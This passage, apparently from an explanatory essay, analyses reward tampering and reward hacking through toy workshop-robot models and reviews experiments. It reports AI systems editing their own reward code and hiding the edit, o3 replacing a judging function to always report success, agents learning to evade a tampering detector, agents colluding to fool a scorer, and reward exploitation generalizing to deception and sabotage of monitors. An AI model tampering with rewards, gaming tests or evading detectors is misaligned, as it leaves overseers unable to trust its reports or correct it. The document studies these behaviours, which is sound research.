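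The robot with 15 units is too small to learn all 20 jobs. Its small size favors tampering, because the tampering rule covers the whole building but its work rules would not. More rooms make this worse. In a building with 1,000 rooms, a robot with only room-specific rules would need 1,002 units before tampering in even one room was worthwhile, while a robot with the general rule would still need only 15.

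### A general rule for honest work

Honest work might also have a general rule, such as "follow the sign on the door". Suppose this rule takes up 5 units and the robot can add room-specific rules as exceptions to it.

| Units of capacity | Room-specific rules only | With a general tampering rule | With general rules for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Works in 5 rooms (30) | Works in 5 rooms (30) | Works everywhere (120) |
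| 8 | Works in 8 rooms (48) | Works in 8 rooms (48) | Tampers in 1 room, works in 19 (123) |
| 14 | Works in 14 rooms (84) | Works in 14 rooms (84) | Tampers in 3 rooms, works in 17 (129) |
| 15 | Works in 15 rooms (90) | Tampers everywhere (180) | Tampers everywhere (180) |
| 20 | Works everywhere (120) | Tampers everywhere (180) | Tampers everywhere (180) |
| 40 | Tampers in 10 rooms, works in 10 (150) | Tampers everywhere (180) | Tampers everywhere (180) |

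The honest rule makes small robots far more useful, but a robot with 15 units of capacity still tampers everywhere. The rule also lowers the capacity at which tampering first appears from 15 units to 8, because a robot that needs only 5 units to do all its work can use the rest for exceptions.

The result changes if training penalizes capacity use instead of capping it. Many learning methods have a graded preference for simpler policies, which is one kind of inductive bias. Suppose each unit of capacity used subtracts c from a policy's score. The general tampering rule then scores 180 − 15c and twenty separate work rules score 120 − 20c, so tampering beats the separate rules at any penalty. The general honest rule scores 120 − 5c, which beats tampering if c is above 6. (If c is above 24, having no rules scores best.) An honest rule that uses little capacity can therefore win if training favors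 simplicity strongly enough. Without such a rule, a stronger preference for simplicity only increases tampering's lead over the separate work rules.

For a language model, the relevant quantity is how much reinforcement learning has to add to what pretraining already provides toward each rule. Nobody has measured this amount for either rule in units like these, so the 5 and the 15 are only examples to show what depends on them.

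### Rules that are short but slow

General rules take less storage but tend to need more computation. A robot with a room-specific rule goes straight to the red dial, while one with the general rule has to look around, work out which device produces the reading and find a way to change it. If this search takes s steps, during which the robot does no work, tampering brings 9 − s. Honest work brings 6, so tampering brings more if the search takes fewer than three steps, the same if it takes three, and less if it takes longer.

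So a robot with a large memory and little time to think might tamper only where it has memorized how, while one with a small memory and plenty of time could tamper anywhere. Limits on planning can also prevent tampering. The robot that looked two steps ahead never tampered, but one that looked three steps ahead did.

This protection is fairly weak in language models because they can write out long chains of reasoning before they act, which lets the same parameters support much more computation. Training may also turn the result of a long search into a quick habit. A robot that spends four steps finding the dial gains nothing in that episode, but if it remembers where the dial is, its next attempt in that room brings 9.

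### What training finds first

Even if a policy fits in the network and runs fast enough, training may take a very long time to reach it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* looks at a policy that chooses among three behaviors. It can fail at its task and get a reward of 0. It can make an honest attempt, which gets 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks. Or it can use a hack that always gets 1.

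Each behavior has a parameter, which training changes at a rate equal to the behavior's probability times its advantage over the policy's average reward. Write f for the probability of an honest attempt, h for the probability of the hack and R for the average reward. The hack gains on honest work if

h(1 − R) > f(0.8 − R).

At first almost every attempt fails, so R is close to 0 and the hack gains on honest work only if h is above 0.8f. If honest attempts start out ten times as likely as hacks, honest work pulls ahead. But as the policy improves, its average reward rises, and honest attempts beat that average by less. When R reaches 0.7, the hack gains on honest work if h is more than f/3. When R reaches 0.79, h only has to be more than f/21.

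A policy that starts out mostly honest can therefore learn the task first and the hack afterward. With exact gradients, enough training always ends at the hack. When Geodesic simulated training from small samples, the outcome also depended on luck. Some runs from a starting point that looked safe under exact gradients sampled the hack early and then kept reinforcing it.

A larger network may be better at finding hacks, but it may also have less to gain from them. If a larger model could solve 99% of the tasks honestly, the hack would yield only 0.01 more reward than honest work, instead of 0.2. If the policy chose only between these two options, gradient flow would then take 20 times as long to raise the probability of a rare hack to one half. Greater ability also reduces the incentive to tamper in the workshop, where tampering has no advantage once honest work yields a reward of 0.9 per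 step.

If two behaviors earn exactly the same reward, training widens the lead of whichever starts out more likely. The same applies to two motives that lead to the same behavior in training, so reward alone can't determine which one a trained policy will have.

### Which motives does training select?

Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model is an attempt to reason about this systematically. In the model, many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI, jointly produce its decisions. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would act differently without it. To predict whether training will strengthen a pattern, we work out which actions it makes more likely, then trace the consequences of those actions through a causal graph. Mallen calls a pattern fit if those consequences lead training to strengthen it.

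Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay that builds on this model, distinguishes three families of motives that can all be about as fit as possible. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to being reinforced or deployed. Schemers have a more distant goal, such as long-term power, and pursue reward because it helps them keep their influence until then. "Kludges" are collections of narrower motives that together produce highly rewarded behavior.

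Three different kinds of robot in the building all receive 180. A kludge has learned 20 separate tampering tricks. A fitness-seeker looks for whatever raises the reading. A schemer secretly wants to fill the warehouse with bolts next year, and tampers now so that training won't change that goal.

The argument for the last two is that they have one goal that applies in every room. Training reinforces a widely useful pattern more often than a narrow one. A kludge also doesn't help with an unfamiliar panel, just as twenty separate habits didn't help with a new foreman. So whenever something unfamiliar comes up in training, reward strengthens the general motive.

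Schemers pursue reward only when it serves their long-term goal, so they need extra reasoning to check whether it does. Redwood Research suggests that if this check never changes what the AI does in training, training might remove it and leave a fitness-seeker, though Redwood still considers fitness-seekers far from certain to arise. Some people take the fact that there are far more possible long-term goals than kinds of fitness-seeking as evidence for schemers, but the number of goals is weak evidence of how easily a network learns each one.

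Kludges need little capacity if training isn't very varied. Suppose the building's 20 panels come in only four designs, and one tampering rule of 3 units works for every panel of a given design. The robot can then tamper everywhere with 12 units, fewer than the general rule needs. Developers may likewise use only a few kinds of reward function. The building's designers would be no better off during training, since the kludge tampers in every room, but this robot would probably leave a panel of a fifth design alone.

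Mallen treats fitness as one consideration among several. Pretraining still accounts for much of current models' behavior. Mallen's model also leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives, which Mallen thinks could matter most.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an online post from 2026, turns the argument about general and narrow motives into equations. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. Its expected reward in one training environment is then

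p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill),

where p is the probability that it reasons about reward. Reward-seeking skill is the average reward when it does, and local skill is the average reward when it relies on whatever else it has learned there.

Four things determine how p changes:

- The starting propensity is the value of p before training, which the post assumes is very small.
- The skill gap is how much more reward the model gets by reasoning about reward than by using its local skill.
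- Learnability is how fast each skill improves with practice. The model practices a skill only when it uses it, so a rarely used skill improves slowly.
- Transfer is how much a change in one environment carries over to others. The tendency to reason about reward can transfer, and so can each of the skills.

In a single environment, reward-seeking and the local skill can both eventually earn the maximum reward, so the outcome depends on which gets there first. Reward-seeking can win if it earns more from the start and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it starts with no advantage but improves fast enough to gain one soon. Otherwise, the model learns the task well enough without thinking about reward, and the pressure to think about it disappears.

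Adding similar environments has the same effect as making skills easier to learn in a single environment, but only to the extent that the skills transfer. If reward-seeking skill transfers well and local skills don't, more environments favor reward-seeking. If reward-seeking skill transfers only about as well as the tendency to reason about reward, then according to the post, more environments favor reward-seeking when there is already a skill gap or when reward-seeking skill is very easy to learn.

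Consider a simplified version with the workshop's numbers. Suppose that, in each room, a robot that thinks about reward initially receives 3 more units of reward than one that follows its habits, and that the habits catch up after 10,000 time units of practice. Under the gradient flow used for the tampering robot, a behavior with an advantage of 3 and a starting probability of one in a million takes about 333,000 time units to rise to a probability of one half. In a single room, the habits catch up long before that.

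Suppose the robot practices in many rooms in parallel, and that thinking about reward in one room strengthens that tendency equally in all of them, while habits don't transfer. With 20 rooms, reward-seeking takes about 16,700 units of time, which is still too slow. With 34, it takes about 9,800, and reward-seeking wins. If the starting probability were one in ten million, reward-seeking would need 334 rooms to win.

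*Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship in its own model. It defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over. This number rises as the starting propensity falls, roughly in a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern held in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another and in which transfer weakened with distance. These simulations assumed that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills, so they don't show that either is true of real models.

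The post acknowledges other simplifications. It assumes that improving at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward, which is probably unrealistic. It also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and adds up the effects of transfer as if they were independent. The post advises against taking the details too seriously and proposes testing its simplified model on small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure transfer directly.

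As one commenter pointed out, the model has no explicit penalty for storing or running a skill. Such a penalty would give a general skill a further advantage over many local ones, as it does in the 20 rooms. But if reasoning about reward only helps a policy that already has the local skill, the benefit might not outweigh the extra penalty. The same commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers widely, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Diverse training favors general skills, and some of these may be ways of doing honest work.

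Reward-seeking in this sense also needn't lead to tampering. In the building example, the robot that seeks a high reading tampers in rooms with open panels but works in rooms with a perfect guard. Diversity can therefore make a policy more responsive to flaws in the reward process without making those flaws more common.

### Do larger models exploit their rewards more?

The first systematic experiments on this question used small, specialized networks. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave agents nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood sugar and playing the video game Riverraid. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. The true reward fell in five of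 the nine cases, and in four of those the behavior changed suddenly at a certain size.

In one traffic case, the agent controls a car joining a highway. The designers want short journeys, but they reward high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway and no longer had to slow down, but average journey time got much worse because the stopped car never finished its journey.

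Training probably found this trick more easily in the larger networks. Even a tiny network could probably store it, since stopping a car seems, if anything, simpler than merging. Pan and colleagues also got lower true reward without changing the network's size, by training for longer, by allowing finer control of the car or, to a slight extent, by giving the COVID agent better information.

The other four rewards did not cause this harm. In Riverraid, for example, an agent rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also scored more points as its capacity grew, because it flew better and passed more checkpoints. Extra capacity can improve the intended behavior as well as the exploit, and which effect is larger depends on the reward.

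Three experiments from 2026 varied the size of language models, and each got a different result. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing a flawed set of tests. A model could cheat by submitting an object that compares as equal to any correct answer, by ending the program early, or by adding a file that changes how the tests run. The last method is close to reward tampering in the strict sense. A program counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of a complete set.

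Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One of their rewards depended only on the form of the response and strongly favored refusing. A much larger model then judged which responses exploited the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a weak AI grader check medical answers against a list of criteria. They measured how often three stronger models all disagreed with the grader about criteria it had just started to count as met.

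| Experiment | Parameters, in billions | Rate of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues, flawed tests | 1.5, 7, 14 | 8%, 48%, 65% |
| Yao and colleagues, reward for form | 2, 4, 8, 32 | 42.6%, 33.2%, 19.1%, 18.3% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak grader | 7, 14, 32 | About 64% at every size by the end of training |

The rates measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row. The rise in the first row may not be entirely due to model size, because the figure for 7 billion parameters matches the one reported for a base model, while the main 14-billion-parameter model had already been trained to follow instructions.

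The trends may differ because some exploits are harder than others. Cheating on the programming tests requires knowledge of how testing software works, which the smallest model may have lacked. Any model can refuse to answer a question, so more capacity helps little with that exploit but may help with the task. In the third experiment, the grader often gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion or just mentioned the right topic, and a model with 7 billion parameters could already write such answers.

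A better reward reduced exploitation in two of these experiments. When Yao and colleagues also rewarded agreement with a reference answer, the exploitation rate fell from 42.6% to 25.5% for the smallest model and from 18.3% to 11.9% for the largest. With the original reward, the largest model still gave a worse response than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger grader, the rate for their smallest model's medical answers stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise during training.

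In another test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for everything else. Repeating the phrase works for every question, and even the smallest model could store such a short rule. The rate of exploitation fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion with one training algorithm, but stayed at 67% to 68% with another. Storage can't explain this difference, since only the algorithm had changed.

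#### One general skill or many tricks?

The programming experiment also gives evidence on whether models learn a general rule for exploiting rewards. Partway through training, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and blocked two of the three exploits in each. Each copy soon relied mainly on the remaining exploit, which made up 85% to 91% of its hacks. Another copy received rewards based on the complete tests, and its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%. When the researchers restored the flawed tests, hacking became common again in 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time.

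They also asked the models about fixed examples of cheating programs. The model that had stopped hacking explained about as often as before why the flawed tests would accept a program that didn't do its job. This suggests a general understanding of the tests that doesn't depend on any particular exploit. But a model that had stored three separate tricks might also switch to whichever one still worked. An exploit that never appeared in training would be a better test of general understanding.

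Other evidence suggests that models learn something general. As reinforcement learning went on in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model increasingly followed hints about what would earn a high "score" or "grade", but it didn't follow them when the same field was labeled "cost" or "loss". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a wider pattern in which exploits learned on one task transfer to others.

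Extrapolating from model size alone would be a mistake for now. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how safety evaluations fail, does not infer a general effect of scale from reward-hacking rates across models, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It also cites a comparison of two models from the same family that are roughly the same size. On a test of reward hacking with software tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time.

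## What have experiments with trained systems found?

Trained systems readily tamper with their reward when training makes tampering possible and rewards it. One language model whose training did not include tampering still tampered, but only in about one trial in 700. Most of the newer experiments measure cheating on tasks in general, and researchers disagree about how much the results show about tampering.

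### Reward stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated 3D world in which an agent can interfere with its own reward. Ordinary simulators send the reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect, but REALab represents the current reward as the distance between two blocks along one axis. The agent learns from whatever distance it reads, and it can push or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block spoils only the next reading, because the system repositions that block whenever it writes a new reward, while moving the other spoils every reading from then on.

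In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on this platform. An agent could collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

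| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward read from the blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

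The ordinary agent, which learned from the blocks, tampered in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. The agent with a secure channel tampered in 6%, probably through accidental collisions, since it gained nothing by moving the blocks. Of the four limits, this experiment is closest to the optimal policy of a known environment, because tampering was available from the start and brought far more reward than apples did, and the researchers waited for training to level off before measuring.

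They also tried to deter tampering by training a second network to detect it from labeled examples. They subtracted a penalty when the detector's output indicated tampering, and ended the episode when it put the probability above 50%. When tested on an agent that had never encountered it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered in 46% of episodes without triggering it. In the workshop, a 40% chance of detection was enough to deter the robot, but only because nothing the robot did could change that chance, whereas an agent that can practice against a detector can lower it.

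The remaining agents learned from approval. An approver rates how good each action is overall, including its later effects, so the agent only has to maximize its next rating. Such an agent has no reason to prepare for tampering. The approval agents tampered when they came across the blocks while gathering apples, but didn't go looking for them.

Decoupled approval also removes the agent's incentive to tamper with the current step's rating. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks for a rating of the other. Training adjusts only its tendency to choose the rated action.

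Suppose the workshop robot is equally likely to work or tamper, the foreman rates working at 0.6 and tampering at 0, and tampering immediately adds 1.0 to whatever rating arrives. If the robot asks the foreman to rate the action it is taking, working scores 0.6 and tampering scores 1.0, so it learns to tamper. If it asks about an independently chosen action, half the ratings of each action arrive while the robot is tampering. This raises both averages by 0.5, to 1.1 for working and 0.5 for tampering, so the robot learns to work.

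The proof requires that tampering add the same amount to every rating. If the robot could raise only its ratings for tampering, the guarantee would fail. In the original workshop example, tampering makes the channel read 1.0 whatever the robot asks. A decoupled robot would learn nothing about the work from those readings, but they wouldn't push it toward tampering either.

The approver in the experiment was a network that had learned the task through a secure channel. A human approver would have to judge each action's long-term effects without that help. The experiment therefore supports the claim that decoupling removes an incentive to tamper, but not that designers can easily obtain the ratings decoupling requires.

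### When training stops short of tampering

In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a language model in a series of environments that gave it increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. It began by echoing users' political views, and later could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished. The researchers then tested it in a new environment where, for the first time, it could edit the code that determined its reward.

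The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those trials, it also hid the edit. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times. Training on milder forms of cheating therefore made tampering more likely, though still rare.

Turner later gave the count as 8 in about 33,000, without explaining the figure. That is close to the number of trials in which the model hid its tampering, but Anthropic counted 45 trials with tampering in all. Both rates are low, but the difference would matter if training then started to reward tampering. With the workshop's payoffs and ordinary gradient flow, a robot that starts at Anthropic's rate takes about 250 time units to reach a tampering probability of one half. One that starts at Turner's rate takes about 1,400, and one that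 starts at one in a million takes 333,000. Learning milder cheating first can therefore save the model most of the time it would otherwise take to discover that tampering earns more reward.

Anthropic also added its usual training for harmlessness, which did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training the model to stop its early flattery reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it.

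The experiment is closest to the limit of training without coverage, since the model's behavior depended entirely on how it generalized from other kinds of cheating. The results can't be used to estimate how ordinary models would behave, because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a scratchpad where it could plan without oversight.

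### When a model grades itself

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests its proof about manipulation on two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. In the first condition, a model graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and that grade was its reward. In the second, it graded itself, but an external measure of its answer determined the reward. The third condition had no self-grading.

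When the larger model's grades were its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy stayed around 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, both were about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded its measured accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so only about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap came from the link to reward. The remaining 0.55 overstates the inflation, because the accuracy measure counts words shared with a reference summary, and even a good summary can use different words.

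The link to reward had a clearer effect on the other two tasks, where the models inflated their grades little or not at all when the grades didn't count. The smaller model still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Grading came after the answer, so the model could do the task and still tamper.

Training covered tampering thoroughly in this experiment because the model wrote a grade on every attempt. The model didn't have to find the reward channel or work out how to change it. This makes the experiment a fair test of the proof, which assumes that manipulation is always available. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model would find a channel that its designers hadn't given it.

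### Rewriting the scorer

Models have also interfered with scorers without an experimenter training them to. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this in tests of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR is an organization that tests the most capable models on software and AI research tasks. On one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead returned an answer the scoring system had already calculated, and it interfered with the timing so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. On another, it replaced the function that judged its programs with one that always reported success.

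METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set. On one task in the second set, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common in the second set because the model could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks were also harder. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on the tasks, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

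Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. In the figures Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs with the original prompt, 16 when told not to cheat, 14 when told not to "reward hack", and 19 when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. These samples are too small to show which prompt works best. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program fit the user's intention, it answered no every time.

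Nobody used METR's scores to train o3, so they were not rewards. METR interprets the cheating as behavior that o3 learned in similar training environments. OpenAI models have reasoned about such tricks during training. In an excerpt that Rogero quotes, one wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." But we can't tell from METR's tests how often o3 had the chance to tamper during training, or how often tampering succeeded. o3's case is probably closest to the limit in which a policy of limited capacity generalizes from some experience of successful cheating.

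Anthropic studied this kind of generalization in a November 2025 paper on its production training environments. Rogero reports that learning to exploit rewards greatly increased other bad behavior, including deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Telling the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable worked better, although researchers don't fully understand why. Evidently, the same exploit can generalize differently depending on whether the model has been told it is allowed. In Turner's blueberry example, the outcome depends on whether training strengthens an action or the reason behind it. In this experiment, the reason, or at least the instructions the model was given, seems to matter.

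### What the newest tests count

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own test results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

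Faisal explains that these rates count tampering with the scorer together with two other kinds of cheating: reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, which did harm but didn't interfere with the scorer. A model with a higher overall rate may therefore tamper with the scorer less often than one with a lower rate.

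The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures cheating. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden string without breaking certain rules. Every model tested for cheating sometimes tried it, and more capable models didn't consistently do so more often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the test's scope, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. Getting an answer from the evaluation software exploits the scoring process without changing how it works.

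METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 worked together to find a general way to fool or tamper with the test's automated scorer, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated without an example to copy, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with no examples, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

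Vaid measured cheating on tests, not tampering. But the experiments show that a model's behavior can depend heavily on what it has just seen, as with Gwern's network that learned to switch levers. A low rate of cheating by isolated agents may not predict what the same model will do after it sees that cheating works.

### Is this gaming or tampering?

In 2025, Turner returned to his argument that reward isn't the optimization target. He distinguished reward optimization, in which an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, from specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. He argued that almost everything researchers had observed was specification gaming. He cited Anthropic's 2024 experiment as support, because the model almost never changed the reward function, even though it easily could have.

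That experiment is weaker support than it seems because training never rewarded the model for tampering. A low tampering rate is therefore consistent with many accounts of what training does. The model might not pursue reward, or it might not have learned that tampering increases reward. In REALab, where training did reward tampering, the rate was 78%.

The REALab agent tampered whether or not it wanted reward, because the definition of tampering doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Turner could make a good case that the agent probably didn't want reward. It may have moved the blocks simply because reward had strengthened that habit, which is how he says reward works.

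Rewriting scoring code meets this definition whenever the score serves as the reward. In the training runs by Beigi and colleagues, the test results were the reward, and one exploit added a file that changed how the tests ran. At least some observed cases are therefore tampering, even if the model's only goal was to pass the tests. o3's replacement of the judging function wasn't reward tampering in the strictest sense, because o3 wasn't trained on METR's scores.

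A designer who wants apples loses them whether the agent wants high readings or just has a habit of moving blocks. The motive matters more for predicting what the agent would do somewhere new. In a room without blocks, the habit would have no effect, but an agent that wanted high readings would look for whatever now produced them.

### Why actions and reasoning don't reveal the motive

Behavior that seems dishonest may come from a misunderstanding. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested OpenAI's Astra on a task meant to measure its "ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition saying that the test was about the model's own thinking, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but the result suggests that Astra might have treated the engine as part of its ability.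 This explanation doesn't work as well for o3's fast program, which o3's own output described as not fitting the user's intention.

A model's written reasoning also doesn't settle whether the model wants reward for its own sake. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AIs think. Or it might want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

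AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning, and that when asked afterward, they described it as wrong less than half the time. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model acted to please the grader without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

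Højmark and colleagues also draw on an earlier study of training against scheming by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, where they work. Some unfinished versions of o3 often searched for and read the grading script, and many reasoned openly about how to pass coding tests and get a high score. The training against scheming also generalized worse when the model was more aware of its graders. The models therefore probably represented the grading process, but reading a script isn't tampering with it, and a model can want to pass a test without wanting reward.

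### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader cause its behavior. They gave two copies of the same model further training on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other, they said that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished by any means. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should behave very differently.

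In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task. A late version of o3, from capabilities-focused training with no safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, but only 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

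The researchers also checked the method on separate copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trying to please. They also tested a version of the model that others had trained to exploit its rewards. That version shifted in favor of the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

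This is better evidence of reward-seeking than cheating rates are, because the two copies of the model differed only in what they believed each party wanted. But the documents had side effects. In the early version of o3, both sets made promise-breaking less common, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The test also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. It may want approval for its own sake, or it may want to avoid having its goals changed. And a model that does what its grader rewards doesn't necessarily want to take over the grader.

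Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which identified an internal representation of the grader. When the researchers suppressed it, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation affected what the model did, whether or not the model mentioned it. But an agent can also use a representation of its grader to do the task well.

### Choosing between the reward and the task

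Turner has set out criteria for a result that would count against his view. A system trained by reinforcement learning would have to face a clear choice between completing the task and getting more reward without completing it, and choose the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. This preference would have to emerge from standard training, without instructions or examples that taught it to maximize reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal.

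A second, stricter prediction also requires evidence that the preference comes from reinforcement learning. Any one of three findings would suffice: the preference also appears in a model that has never read about AI, it remains after researchers remove stereotypes about AIs behaving badly, or a credible analysis traces it to reinforcement learning alone. Turner doesn't expect reward optimizers to emerge spontaneously, though he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

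None of the experiments above meets the first set of criteria. The ordinary REALab agent tampered in more than 70% of episodes, but this was on a single task, where the apples also brought reward. o3 cheated in every run on one of METR's tasks, but at a much lower rate across the larger set. The self-grading models could get reward for their grades whatever they did on the task. Højmark and colleagues gave their models a choice closer to the required one, but the models could not alter the reward signal.

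Suppose the robot in the workshop can press one of two buttons. The left one makes the panel read 1.0 but produces no parts. The right one finishes the parts but makes the panel read 0. Suppose also that designers sometimes tell the robot, truthfully, that they won't use the reading to train it.

| What drives the robot | Reading used for training | Reading not used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Wants finished parts and expects training to leave this goal intact | Right | Right |
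| Wants a high reading for its own sake | Left | Left |
| Wants a distant goal and expects reward to protect it from training | Left | No preference |
| Has a habit of turning a familiar kind of dial | Depends on the button's resemblance to the dial | Depends on the button's resemblance to the dial |

Ordinary tampering doesn't distinguish the last three robots, since each may tamper when it finds a familiar panel. Designers can use the buttons to tell them apart, especially by varying how the buttons look and whether the reading counts for training. The buttons also make the difference between the first two robots easier to see, because the parts and the reading no longer occur together.

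However, the test works only if the robot believes what its designers tell it, and current models often suspect that they are being tested. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model writes that it should side with the user because graders will reward that. A robot with the same suspicion would press the right-hand button to please its examiners, even if it wanted reward.
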